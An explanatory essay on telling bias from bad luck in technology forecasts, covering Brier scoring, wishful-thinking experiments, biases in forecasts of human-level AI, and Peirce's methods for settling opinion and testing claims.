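# Removing expectation and bias from forecasts of future technology

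## What is a biased forecast, and how can bias be told from bad luck?

Technology forecasting is the practice of estimating what machines and techniques will be able to do, and by when. Governments use these estimates to plan research budgets and regulation, and firms use them to time investments. But the people who know a technology well enough to forecast it usually have a stake in the answer, such as a salary, a grant, or a long public record of saying that it will or won't work. Their forecasts may therefore reflect their hopes more than the evidence. Psychologists, statisticians and philosophers have proposed many remedies. Some train the forecaster, while others make people write down a prediction before anyone can know the result, hide facts that could sway whoever judges it, or have opponents work on the same question.

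A method can make forecasts more accurate without changing their bias, so evidence that one of these remedies improves accuracy does not show that it removes bias. Explaining how this happens requires a way of scoring forecasts and a fairly strict definition of bias.

### How to score a forecast

A probability forecast is a stated chance that a defined event will happen by a defined date, such as "There is a 70% chance that an airline will carry paying passengers in a hydrogen-powered aircraft by the end of 2035." "Hydrogen aircraft are coming" is not a probability forecast because it has no probability or date. Once the outcome is known, the question is called resolved, and anyone can score the forecasts on it.

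One resolved question is weak evidence about a forecaster, because someone who gives an event a 70% chance also allows a 30% chance that it won't happen. Scoring therefore uses collections of forecasts, which can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated chances match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events a forecaster gives a 70% chance happen. Discrimination means giving higher chances to events that happen than to events that don't. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, and is useless for deciding when to take an umbrella.

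Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for the US Weather Bureau that reflects both qualities. For each question, take the gap between the stated chance *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square it, and average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2; his figures below are half of what he printed.)

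Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and six happen. Each of the six adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total error, and each of the four that don't happen adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The total is 2.80, and dividing by the ten events gives a Brier score of 0.28. If the forecaster had said 60% every time, the six would have added 0.16 each and the four 0.36 each, for a score of 0.24. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so the 80% forecasts did worse than treating every event as a coin flip.

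Someone who believes the chance of an event is *q* but states *p* can expect a Brier score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating and hedging both make the expected score worse. Brier wanted this property because other scoring schemes gave weather forecasters a reason to state something other than what they thought. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

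Discrimination shows up as an improvement over the best forecast that gives the same probability every time. In Brier's example of ten actual rain forecasts, it rained three times. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecasts, which varied, scored a better 0.095.

Without a comparison of this kind, a good-looking record means little. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, retell the case of John Finley, a US Army sergeant who reported in 1884 that over 96% of his predictions of whether a tornado would occur were right. Tornadoes had occurred on only 51 of 2,803 occasions, so always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley did have skill, since 28 of his 100 predictions that a tornado would occur were correct, about fifteen times what chance would give.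 His overall percentage didn't measure that skill, and critics, including the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, soon offered better measures.

### Bias, noise and luck

Bias is error in the same direction across many forecasts. Noise is scatter in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome and has no consistent direction. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a fair coin. A researcher tosses it twice, and forecasters give the chance of two heads. The scores in the last column follow from this set-up.

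| Forecaster | Stated chance of two heads | Average forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | always 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Also sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
| Thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | always 36% | 36% | 0.200 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one | 0% or 50% | 25% | 0.250 |

The forecaster with the wrong idea of the coin is biased, and the one who watches an unrelated toss is noisy. Here, noise reduces accuracy more than bias does. The noisy forecaster gives the same numbers, equally often, as the one who has seen the first toss. Nobody could tell them apart in a single round, but over many rounds only the informed forecaster's 50% forecasts are correlated with getting two heads.

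Satopää and colleagues build a statistical model on this idea. The event happens if a hidden sum of signals, *Z\**, is above zero, and the forecaster works from a personal reading of those signals, *Z*. Bias is the difference between the two averages, E[*Z*] − E[*Z\**]. Information is the covariance of *Z* with *Z\**, roughly how far the two move together. Noise is the variance in *Z* that remains after subtracting this covariance. The model must assume that forecasters don't know their own bias and noise, because if they did, they would correct for them and neither would show up in their forecasts.

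When Satopää and colleagues applied the model to four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, they found that every intervention that had raised accuracy did so mainly by reducing noise, even training meant to remove bias. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that a simple average of many people's forecasts also improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. This makes sense because averaging cancels individuals' random errors but not a bias that everyone shares.

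Bias in this model is a lean towards "it will happen" or towards "it won't", so wishful thinking may not show up as bias. Suppose a forecaster always shades her forecasts towards what she wants, and she wants "yes" on half the questions and "no" on the other half. Her shading cancels out in the average, and if her wishes are unrelated to the outcomes, the model will treat it as noise. Detecting wishful thinking requires measuring her errors relative to the outcomes she wanted.

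Bad luck, unlike bias, lies in the outcomes rather than the forecasts. If the ten events above each had an 80% chance, independently of one another, six or fewer would happen about 12% of the time, so bad luck could reasonably explain the forecaster's record. With a hundred such events, the chance that sixty or fewer would happen is less than one in a hundred thousand. Only more forecasts can reduce the effect of luck, and they have to be on separate questions, because ten forecasts that all depend on the price of one metal provide little more evidence than one.

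### Wanting, expecting and being committed

A consistent lean can come from wanting an outcome, from expecting it, or from having promised it to other people.

Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. Kunda (1990), reviewing research on motivated reasoning, found considerable evidence that people tend to arrive at the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. That is probably not very hard to do for a technology twenty years off, when the data are patchy and there is no agreed method.

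An expectation effect is the tendency to see or record what one already expected to find, whether or not one wanted to find it. An engineer who has watched nine prototypes fail may record an ambiguous test of the tenth as another failure, even though she hopes it worked. She has good reason to expect failure, because the first nine failures are evidence about the tenth prototype. She makes an error if she lets that expectation influence how she reads the new test and then treats the test as independent confirmation.

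Prior commitment is a public position, career, investment or identity that gives a forecaster something to lose by changing a forecast. It can bias the stated forecast alone or the private belief as well. For example, a professor who wrote a book on why some machine will never work, but has quietly changed his mind, might give his real estimate if he could do so anonymously. Anonymity would not remove the bias if he had talked himself into believing the book's claim.

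### Telling the causes apart

The forecaster who said 80% ten times and was right six times may be overconfident, turning every mild leaning into near-certainty. She may not have known how often projects of that kind run late, or she may have hoped all ten predictions would come true. Her score is 0.28 in each case, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

A fuller record can rule out some explanations. Brier published a series of 85 rain forecasts in which rain fell only about half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more, and about 40% of the time when it was between 60% and 79%. If the forecaster had been overconfident at both ends of the scale, rain should also have been too frequent when it was called unlikely, but it fell 7% of the time when the stated chance was under 20%. So the forecasts leaned towards rain. The table can't show why. The forecaster may have overrated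 the signs of rain, or may have thought it worse to miss rain than to give a false alarm. On the second motive, Ebert and Milne quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy as saying that warnings of rare, severe events tend to outnumber the events because people generally think missing a disaster is worse than giving a false alarm.

Enthusiasts who dismiss bad news about a technology are not necessarily engaging in motivated thinking, because someone with good earlier grounds for confidence *should* suspect a surprising negative result. Andrew Little, a political scientist, shows formally in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* that, under a natural model of belief, anyone influenced by wishes has a fully rational counterpart who started from different assumptions and holds identical beliefs after any piece of evidence. Many experiments fail to separate these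 two explanations. The two standard designs switch a study's conclusion or the party that endorses a claim, but Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that this changes other things besides the motive, such as how credible the claim looks to that reader.

Assigning the motive at random works better. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, did this with real US ballot propositions. They told some people to argue for a proposition and others to argue against it, and randomised whether people learned their side before or after reading the same four pieces of information. The order can't matter to a rational learner, who ends up with the same information either way. Yet among people who learned their side afterwards, those arguing for the proposition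 were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12%. The larger gap suggests that knowing their side changed how people handled the evidence.

A companion experiment randomised party endorsements instead of sides. The endorsements changed people's voting intentions a great deal, but no more when they came first, as one would expect if people treat their party's view as information. Having a side to argue is more like having a commitment than a wish, and voting intentions are not forecasts, so the result applies to technology forecasts only by analogy, although the same design can be used for them directly.

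Nobody can randomly assign people to careers in fusion research, so observers often compare people who have the same information but different stakes, such as a firm's engineers who hold shares and those who don't. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would give, because people buy shares in what they already believe in, so the belief may have produced the stake. Comparing the same person's forecasts from before and after they acquired the stake helps somewhat, provided that nothing else changed in between.

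The remaining option is to check whether a forecaster's errors across many questions lean towards her wishes. This means recording beforehand which outcome she wants on each question. Suppose she gives an 80% chance to each of ten events she hopes for and a 40% chance to each of ten she fears, and six events in each group happen. Her forecasts were 20 percentage points too high for the events she hoped for and 20 too low for those she feared. General overconfidence would not produce that pattern, and ignorance would do so only by accident. But someone who wants all technology to move fast, and who also overestimates its speed for reasons unrelated to her wishes, will show the same lean, so the questions should include fast developments that she dreads.

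### Why technology is hard to score

Telling bias from bad luck requires many resolved questions, which technology forecasters usually lack, unlike weather forecasters, who get new ones every day. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, is an extreme case. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that there are no resolved forecasts of its arrival to check anyone's calibration against. Forecasters can build a record on short-term questions, such as whether an AI system will pass a certain score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) by next year. We don't know whether good calibration on those questions carries over to vaguer ones about events decades away.

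A vague target is enough on its own to make a forecast very hard to prove wrong, because the forecaster hasn't said which of several similar outcomes he means. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. The two targets sound nearly alike, but the dates are 69 years apart.

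Moore's law shows how a forecast can seem more accurate than it was when its terms keep changing. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, correctly predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for about a decade. In 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling every two years, and the popular version became a doubling of performance every eighteen months. Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, measured memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found a doubling about every 26 months. He argues that the law is several laws, each replacing the last as the industry changed, and that this is largely why it looks like one long success.

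Moore's law is also the standard example of a forecast that changes its own outcome. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore and his closest associates promoted the law heavily and set up national and then international roadmaps to fix the industry's pace. Firms built production schedules around it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues). Mollick gives much of the credit to competition. In Mollick's account, when most American firms were late with a new generation of memory chips around 1980, Japanese firms delivered on time and took the market, whereas in earlier years the whole industry would have been late. So it's hard to say how much of the pace came from belief in the law.

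Forecasts that influence their own outcomes are hard to score. A hopeful forecast may come true because it attracted money and engineers, and it will then get the same Brier score as if it had come from insight. A pessimistic forecast may also score well because it reduced investment and slowed the technology down. Nobody can rerun history without the forecast to check whether it would still have been right.

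## Do hopes and prior commitments distort forecasts of technology?

People who want an outcome usually expect it too. Before the 1932 US presidential election, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters predicted that he would win, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted a win for Hoover. Krizan and Windschitl point out in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007) that this correlation doesn't prove that the wish caused the expectation. What voters know about a candidate may shape both, and some voters come to support whichever candidate seems likely to win. To test whether wishes change forecasts, researchers have to control which outcome people want.

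### Experiments that assign a preference

Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, used a recorded basketball game to test how wishes affect forecasts. A coin flip assigned each of 269 students a team, red or white, and the students were promised a candy bar if their team won. They watched about six minutes of play, stopping with ten seconds left, when white had the ball but trailed by a point. Some then predicted which team would win, and the others said which team was more likely to win. These questions are logically the same, and both groups chose between the same two teams. Yet 75% of the students who made a prediction picked their own team, compared with 49% of those who judged likelihood, which is about what one would expect if the wish had no effect.

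Students with the white team, which was in the weaker position, produced nearly all of this difference. When asked for a prediction, 74% of them said white would win, but only 31% said white was more likely to win. Park and colleagues think that people treat a request for a prediction as more of an invitation to give a hunch. In a separate experiment people did rate it that way, though the difference was modest. If so, many white supporters could see that red was better placed but still made the hopeful guess that white would win. Something similar seems to happen in industry, since Park and colleagues cite a study in which many petroleum experts predicted that an exploratory well would succeed while giving it less than a 30% chance.

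Asking for a likelihood is therefore an easy safeguard, but it doesn't always remove the bias. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with an obstacle race and 314 students, who faced an unpleasant writing task if their runner lost. This time 82% predicted that their own runner would win, and 68% said he was more likely to win. The runner in second place was judged more likely to win by 44% of the students assigned to him, compared with 15% of those assigned to the leader. Students were assigned their runners at random, so the preference must have affected some of the likelihood judgements too.

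Krizan and Windschitl reviewed 17 earlier reports in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and participants had no control over it. Most used games of chance, such as drawing cards. When participants predicted the result, the odds that they would predict an outcome were 2.26 times as high if it was desirable as if it was undesirable, enough to raise the share predicting it from 40% to 60%. When they judged likelihoods instead, desirability had almost no effect on average (0.01 standard deviations). In more natural settings, the effect on likelihood judgments was 0.20 standard deviations, which is conventionally small, and this estimate comes from only five samples with very mixed results. Rewarding or urging accuracy made little difference to the predictions, although there were too few studies to be sure.

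Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu have doubted for decades that wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely. In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), they showed people grids and jars of beads in two colours and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colours. The estimates were no higher when the draw would bring a gain than when it would bring a loss. *Predicting World Cup Results* (Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar, 2008) at first seemed to show wishful thinking, because people gave a football team a higher chance of winning if they would earn money from its win than if they would earn money from its loss. But people also rated a team more likely to win when the researchers drew attention to it with no money at stake, so attention alone might explain the first result. Similarly, an engineer who spends every day on one battery design could overrate its chances just because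 she is focused on it.

### Football fans who were paid for accuracy

These experiments may understate the effect of strong wishes, because a candy bar gives people little reason to want an outcome. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) studied fans of American football teams. Each week of the 2008 season, fans predicted the winner and points margin of every game. They could earn up to $3.50 a week for accuracy, and the best performer each week won a $50 gift card. The analysis covers the 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the 17 weekly surveys.

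These fans predicted a win for their favourite team 69% of the time, though the teams won only half their games. Fans were about 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite. The gap was still 16 points after Massey and colleagues allowed for the bookmakers' forecast, the team's quality and how well the fan knew it. The bias was as strong after four months as after four weeks, even though fans' predictions about their own teams had become more closely correlated with the results. A forecaster's growing accuracy is therefore poor evidence that hope has stopped biasing their forecasts.

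These fans were not randomly assigned to teams, so they may have differed from other people in ways the controls missed. Massey and colleagues also found that fans were more likely to predict a win in weeks when they wanted it more. But the fans rated their desire after predicting, so expecting a win may have made them want it more. The main analysis also used predicted winners, the kind of answer Park and colleagues found most open to hunches. The bias might have been smaller if the fans had given probabilities.

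There are reasons to expect both more and less wishful thinking about technology. Krizan and Windschitl suggest that people do less of it when they know that someone will check their answer. Football fans' predictions are checked within days, whereas a forecast for 2050 may not be checked until after the forecaster's career has ended. But Krizan and Windschitl left out cases where people can influence the outcome, because there a wish can be good evidence. A runner who badly wants to win will train harder and is right to expect a better result. Similarly, when a laboratory has the money to try to build a machine, its desire to do so can be evidence that it will succeed.

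### What survives of a famous finding about AI experts

The non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned a collection of public predictions about AI going back to the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The dates were often fifty years apart, yet 34 of the 95 fell between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made. One popular explanation is that such a date makes the forecaster's work look relevant but can't be proved wrong during their career.

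Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether the hope of escaping death distorts forecasts. According to the "Maes–Garreau law", forecasters predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions Armstrong and Sotala could check, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how and when advanced AI might arrive, produced a cleaned-up version of the collection, the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. In it, the correlation between age and predicted time to AI is −0.017, which is effectively zero. The hope of escaping death therefore doesn't seem to have influenced the predicted dates.

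The paper became better known for its claim that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but that claim rests on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that marked whether a forecaster had argued from expert authority rather than, for example, from a model. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction, but Sarma and colleagues repeated the claim in their 2026 report for the research organisation RAND.

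Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, argues that other evidence still supports the case against expert timelines: experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychologists find that people develop expertise in tasks that give them feedback, which predicting the arrival of AI does not. These points are fair, but AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) points out that disagreement proves only that many individual forecasts are wrong, and the whole set could still be informative. Disagreement also doesn't reveal bias, since noise would produce it too. The failed predictions are better evidence that forecasters lean towards early dates, but there were only 15, and most of the other predicted dates hadn't yet arrived in 2012.

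The preference for dates a couple of decades away survives as well, because it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. When Armstrong sorted the forecasters again for Grace's post, 36% of all predictions lay 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among researchers working specifically on AGI, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. With the categories corrected, then, the groups look rather different. AI Impacts found the same in the median year by which forecasters seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not:

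| Group | Predictions made since 2000 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

These groups are tiny, and sorting people into them took some guesswork. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* also mentions a survey in which computer scientists and other academics gave fairly similar dates. If the differences between the groups are real, either some groups know more than others or at least one group is biased.

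### Who enters the field, and who speaks up

A field can be too optimistic even if no one in it is thinking wishfully. Suppose equally well-informed students guess when human-level AI will arrive, and their guesses spread evenly from 2030 to 2090. If only those who guess a year before 2050 go into AI research, the field's median guess will be 2040, while the median for all the students is 2060. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that something like this has happened twice, once when people chose AI and again when some of them chose AGI. It treats the gaps between the groups' forecasts as a rough upper limit on the effect, about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, but acknowledges that expertise could also explain the gaps.

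Asking students to forecast dates before they choose a career, and again some years later, would help to separate selection from learning. If selection is responsible, the students who go on to become AI researchers will already have given earlier dates than the others. If they learned something that outsiders don't know, their dates should move after they join the field. Training individual researchers to be more objective wouldn't necessarily correct a bias that comes from who enters the field.

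Early dates are also more likely to reach the public. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has a more exciting book to write, and more to warn people about, than someone who expects it in a hundred. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* adds that people who compile forecasts can miss late ones even when they are stated. For example, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. The MIRI collection included Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but not Kapor's. Very late forecasts can also attract publicity, since "never" is a striking prediction too.

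To estimate the size of this effect, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, who answer questions they didn't choose, usually anonymously. About half the surveys gave later dates than the statements and the rest gave roughly the same dates, which suggests a bias of less than ten years in the median. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people, and it would be better to compare each person's public statement with their own anonymous answer. Surveys can also attract a skewed sample, so Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for participation bias in their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

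### Motives for early and late dates

Companies have an obvious motive to say AGI is close, because optimistic forecasts bring in money and talent. Sarma and colleagues note that much of the evidence on how far AI already speeds up AI research comes from researchers at the leading laboratories, who have an incentive to emphasise it. Non-profits and universities have a stake too. An institute that advises governments on dangerous technology, for example, matters more if the danger is near. Among people who all know one another, the desire for status can also encourage forecasts that AGI is close. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors.

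But some stakes reward accuracy. Sarma and colleagues treat the huge sums invested in AI as a fairly informative signal because investors lose money if they are wrong, though they note that markets can be irrational. The effect of a stake depends on whether the forecaster gains from being right or from being believed. A founder who plans to sell shares next year, for example, gains if buyers believe a forecast for 2035, and will have the money long before anyone can check it.

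Forecasters also have reasons to give late dates. AI research has gone through "AI winters", periods when funding dried up after the field failed to deliver what it had promised. A researcher who remembers one has good reason to sound cautious, both for the field's sake and for her own. Her colleagues will remind her of a failed ten-year forecast, but she will probably never have to answer for saying "not this century". Krizan and Windschitl mention that people can also hold down their private expectations for fear of being wrong or disappointed.

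Commitment to a rival research programme may also affect a forecast. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that current systems lack a model of the world and can't reason about causes, and he has proposed a different architecture. His alternative would matter less if the current approach led to AGI. But he may have proposed it because he had already concluded that the current approach would fall short. Similarly, someone who founded a company to build AGI may have done so because she already thought it was close.

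Hope can also bias people towards a late date for AGI, for instance if it would make their profession redundant or they think it could be catastrophic. Many people who forecast AGI soon are afraid of it, so simple wishful thinking can't explain their dates, although a desire for status or a prior commitment might. General enthusiasm for technology doesn't explain everything either, since forecasters have underestimated AI while overestimating green technology.

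Finding a motive behind a forecast doesn't show that it is wrong. Investors in AI in 2019 had a financial reason to talk up its prospects, and they were right that it was about to improve very quickly.

### Could the optimists simply know more?

The median forecast was 2033 among AGI researchers in the MIRI collection and 2051 among other AI researchers. By early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, the central estimate for AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing power was in the 2030s. Outsiders have thus moved towards the optimists, as we would expect if the optimists had seen something early. This is only suggestive, because AGI hasn't arrived and the newer forecasts could share the older ones' bias. Insiders can also misjudge their own experience. In one trial, experienced programmers thought that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

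Differences in information and employer can't fully explain why forecasts differ. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. These people may still differ in how many shares they own or in what they have said publicly. But a public position doesn't always stop people from changing their minds. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030.

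Questions that resolve within a year or two could help distinguish knowledge from bias. Organisers would record each forecaster's employer, shareholdings, past statements and hopes, then ask everyone for probabilities on the same milestones. Suppose there are twenty milestones and AI systems reach ten of them. Insiders who know more might give 70% to the ten that are reached and 30% to the ten that are missed, for a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. Without special knowledge, enthusiasts might give 70% to all twenty and sceptics 30%. Both groups would score 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. Organisers could then check whether forecasters' biases match their recorded interests, past statements and hopes.

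The result of such a test depends heavily on how many milestones AI reaches. If it reached sixteen of the twenty, the enthusiasts would score better than the sceptics, 0.17 against 0.41, even though neither group could tell which milestones AI would reach. Enthusiasts with no special knowledge will look like the better forecasters during a few years of fast progress, and sceptics will during a slow period.

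## What did Peirce propose for settling opinion, and what does it ask of a forecaster?

Charles Sanders Peirce, one of the critics of Finley's tornado forecasts, thought that most people are "naturally more sanguine and hopeful than logic would justify". In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he wrote that experience keeps shrinking our hopes, that a lifetime of it doesn't usually cure our optimism, and that this optimism is likely to be extravagant where no experience checks it. Forecasts of technology decades away are a clear case. Peirce is best known as a philosopher but mostly worked as a scientist, in astronomy, chemistry and the measurement of the earth. His remedy was to look for methods that would give the same answer whatever the inquirer hoped, rather than to try harder to be objective.

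### Four ways to end a doubt

Peirce describes belief as a habit that guides what we do, and doubt as an uneasy state that we try to escape. He calls the struggle to get from doubt to belief "inquiry", and says its only aim is to settle opinion. People like to think that they want a true opinion and not merely a settled one, but once they firmly believe something they are satisfied, whether it is true or not. He then compares four ways of settling opinion and asks which of them can last. (The examples from technology below are illustrations and don't come from Peirce.)

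Someone who uses the method of *tenacity* picks an answer, keeps repeating it and avoids anything that might disturb it. A friend once begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. An investor in hydrogen cars does much the same if she cancels every newsletter that reports on batteries. Peirce admits that this method can make a person happy and sees no objection to it if it works, but he thinks it rarely will. The investor will keep meeting people who disagree with her, and in some saner moment it will occur to her that their opinions may be as good as her own.

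Under the method of *authority*, an institution chooses the answer, teaches it and silences anyone who disagrees. Suppose an energy ministry announces that fusion will supply the national grid by 2040, makes every department plan around that date, and stops consulting engineers who doubt it. Peirce thinks authority works better and lasts longer than tenacity because it settles the opinion of a whole community. But no institution can control opinion on every subject, and a few people will always notice that people in other countries and other centuries have believed something else. An engineer who learns that a neighbouring ministry expects fusion in 2070 may realise that she believes the 2040 forecast only because of where she works.

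People who reject both methods may talk freely and settle on whatever seems "agreeable to reason", which Peirce calls the *a priori* method. Plato found it reasonable that the distances between the heavenly spheres should match the lengths of strings that sound in harmony. Similarly, one seminar on the future might agree that technology always accelerates, and another that every technology levels off. Peirce respects this method more than tenacity or authority, but he says it turns inquiry into a matter of taste, and taste follows fashion. Much expert talk about distant technology is probably of this kind.

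The method of *science* settles opinion by "something upon which our thinking has no effect". It assumes that real things exist independently of our opinions and affect our senses in regular ways, so that anyone who investigates long enough will reach the same conclusion. A firm that believes its new battery keeps 80% of its capacity after 2,000 charges could have a laboratory with no stake in the result test some of the batteries. Peirce says this is the only one of his four methods that people can follow wrongly. A laboratory can run a bad test, and further tests can expose the error, whereas anything the stubborn investor does to protect her belief is correct by the standard of tenacity.

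A forecaster, then, must above all test her forecasts against something she can't influence. This isn't always possible with technology, because what forecasters think can affect the outcome. Moore's law, for example, helped set the pace it predicted.

### Turning a claim into a question

No one could test the claim "human-level AI by 2030" as it stands. Peirce gave a rule for such cases in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), and philosophers call it the pragmatic maxim. We find out what an idea means by working out what practical effects its object could conceivably have, because our idea of those effects is our whole idea of the object. Calling something hard, for example, means that many other substances won't scratch it, and calling it heavy means that it will fall if nothing holds it up.

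Peirce applied the rule to the dispute between Catholics and Protestants over whether communion wine is really blood. He said it is foolish for them to think they disagree if they agree about every effect the wine has on the senses. The same goes for two forecasters who agree on everything machines will be able to do in 2030 but argue about whether the machines will be "truly" intelligent.

To apply the maxim, a forecaster can start by asking what a believer in human-level AI by 2030 expects to see that a doubter does not. If the believer replies that AI will do office work as well as people can, the forecaster has to specify which work, under what conditions, and who will judge it. The resulting question might be, "By 31 December 2030, will a single AI system do at least as well as hired professionals on 90% of 500 remote jobs, given the same files and deadlines? The jobs will be drawn at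 random from those that clients posted that year, and the judges will not know who did the work."

This question leaves out physical work and cost. Another believer may have meant that machines will replace most workers, a different effect that could come much later. The maxim covers all the conceivable effects, so no single question can capture the whole meaning of "human-level AI", and several questions are better than one.

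Peirce imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything touches it. He said that whether it was hard is a matter of how we choose to arrange our words, not a question of fact. That answer is difficult to accept for an AI system, which might be able to do 90% of the jobs even if its owner never let anyone test it. Forecasters don't need to settle the philosophical point, but they should state in advance how the question resolves if nobody runs the test.

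### Guess, deduce, test

Peirce thought science moves in a cycle. The inquirer guesses an explanation, deduces what else ought to happen if the guess is right, and tests whether it does. His example in his seventh Lowell lecture (1903) is the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who noticed that the speed of light had the same value as a constant in the theory of electricity. Maxwell guessed that light is an electromagnetic oscillation. The guess explained a known effect of magnetism on light and led to predictions of a quite different kind, including radio waves and the pressure that light exerts on objects.

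Such predictions are valuable because they would be surprising if the guess were wrong. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo centres her reading of Peirce on this idea. In *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis* (2005), she says that a hypothesis passes a "severe test" if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have revealed an error if there had been one. This probability is how often a procedure like this one would catch a mistake, not how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

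Peirce ranked evidence by strength. The weakest kind, which he called the "pooh-pooh argument", is accepting a claim because nothing has yet shown it to be false. "No machine has ever done this, so none will" is an example, and it can look sound for decades before suddenly failing. Evidence that a known pattern has continued is better, and a successful prediction of a new kind is better still. The strongest evidence is a result for which the inquirer can calculate how unlikely it would have been by chance.

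Suppose someone guesses that a language model solves mathematics problems by reasoning rather than by recalling its training data. A rising score on an old exam is weak support, because recall could also produce it. A high score on problems that mathematicians wrote after the model's training ended is much stronger support, because a model that only recalled would probably fail. Similarly, for theories about the pace of technology, another year of a trend only slightly supports a particular explanation of it, because most rival explanations predicted the same thing.

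### Naming the property first

A prediction loses much of its force if the inquirer picks it after seeing the results. Peirce therefore insisted on predesignation, the rule that inquirers must name the property they are testing before they examine the sample. In an example from Mayo, researchers who want to show the benefits of hormone replacement therapy compare treated and untreated women on 20 factors, such as memory, and test only the one with an impressive improvement. They use the usual standard, which a useless treatment would pass 5% of the time on any one factor. If the therapy does nothing and the factors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 will pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

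Similarly, a writer who thinks AI progress has stalled can search 20 benchmarks for one where scores have flattened, and a writer who thinks it is speeding up can search the same 20 for a sudden jump. Both will report accurate figures without having tested their views. Researchers now enforce Peirce's rule through pre-registration, which creates a dated record.

Peirce also required the sample to be random, or nearly so. A forecaster who chooses which of her old predictions to mention breaks this rule. Peirce showed that a somewhat unfair sample weakens a conclusion but may not destroy it, and Mayo notes that this is particularly so when the true share is near 0 or 1. Suppose a correct prediction is twice as likely as a wrong one to appear in a forecaster's retrospective. If she was right half the time, she will seem to have been right 67% of the time, but if she was right 95% of the time,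 she will seem to have been right only 97% of the time. Peirce also recommended drawing a second sample by a different method, because it will probably be unfair in a different way.

Mayo acknowledges that Peirce let inquirers break either rule in some cases. She thinks other methods can do the same job if they account for how the inquirer chose the data and the hypothesis. The writer with 20 benchmarks, for example, could report all of them.

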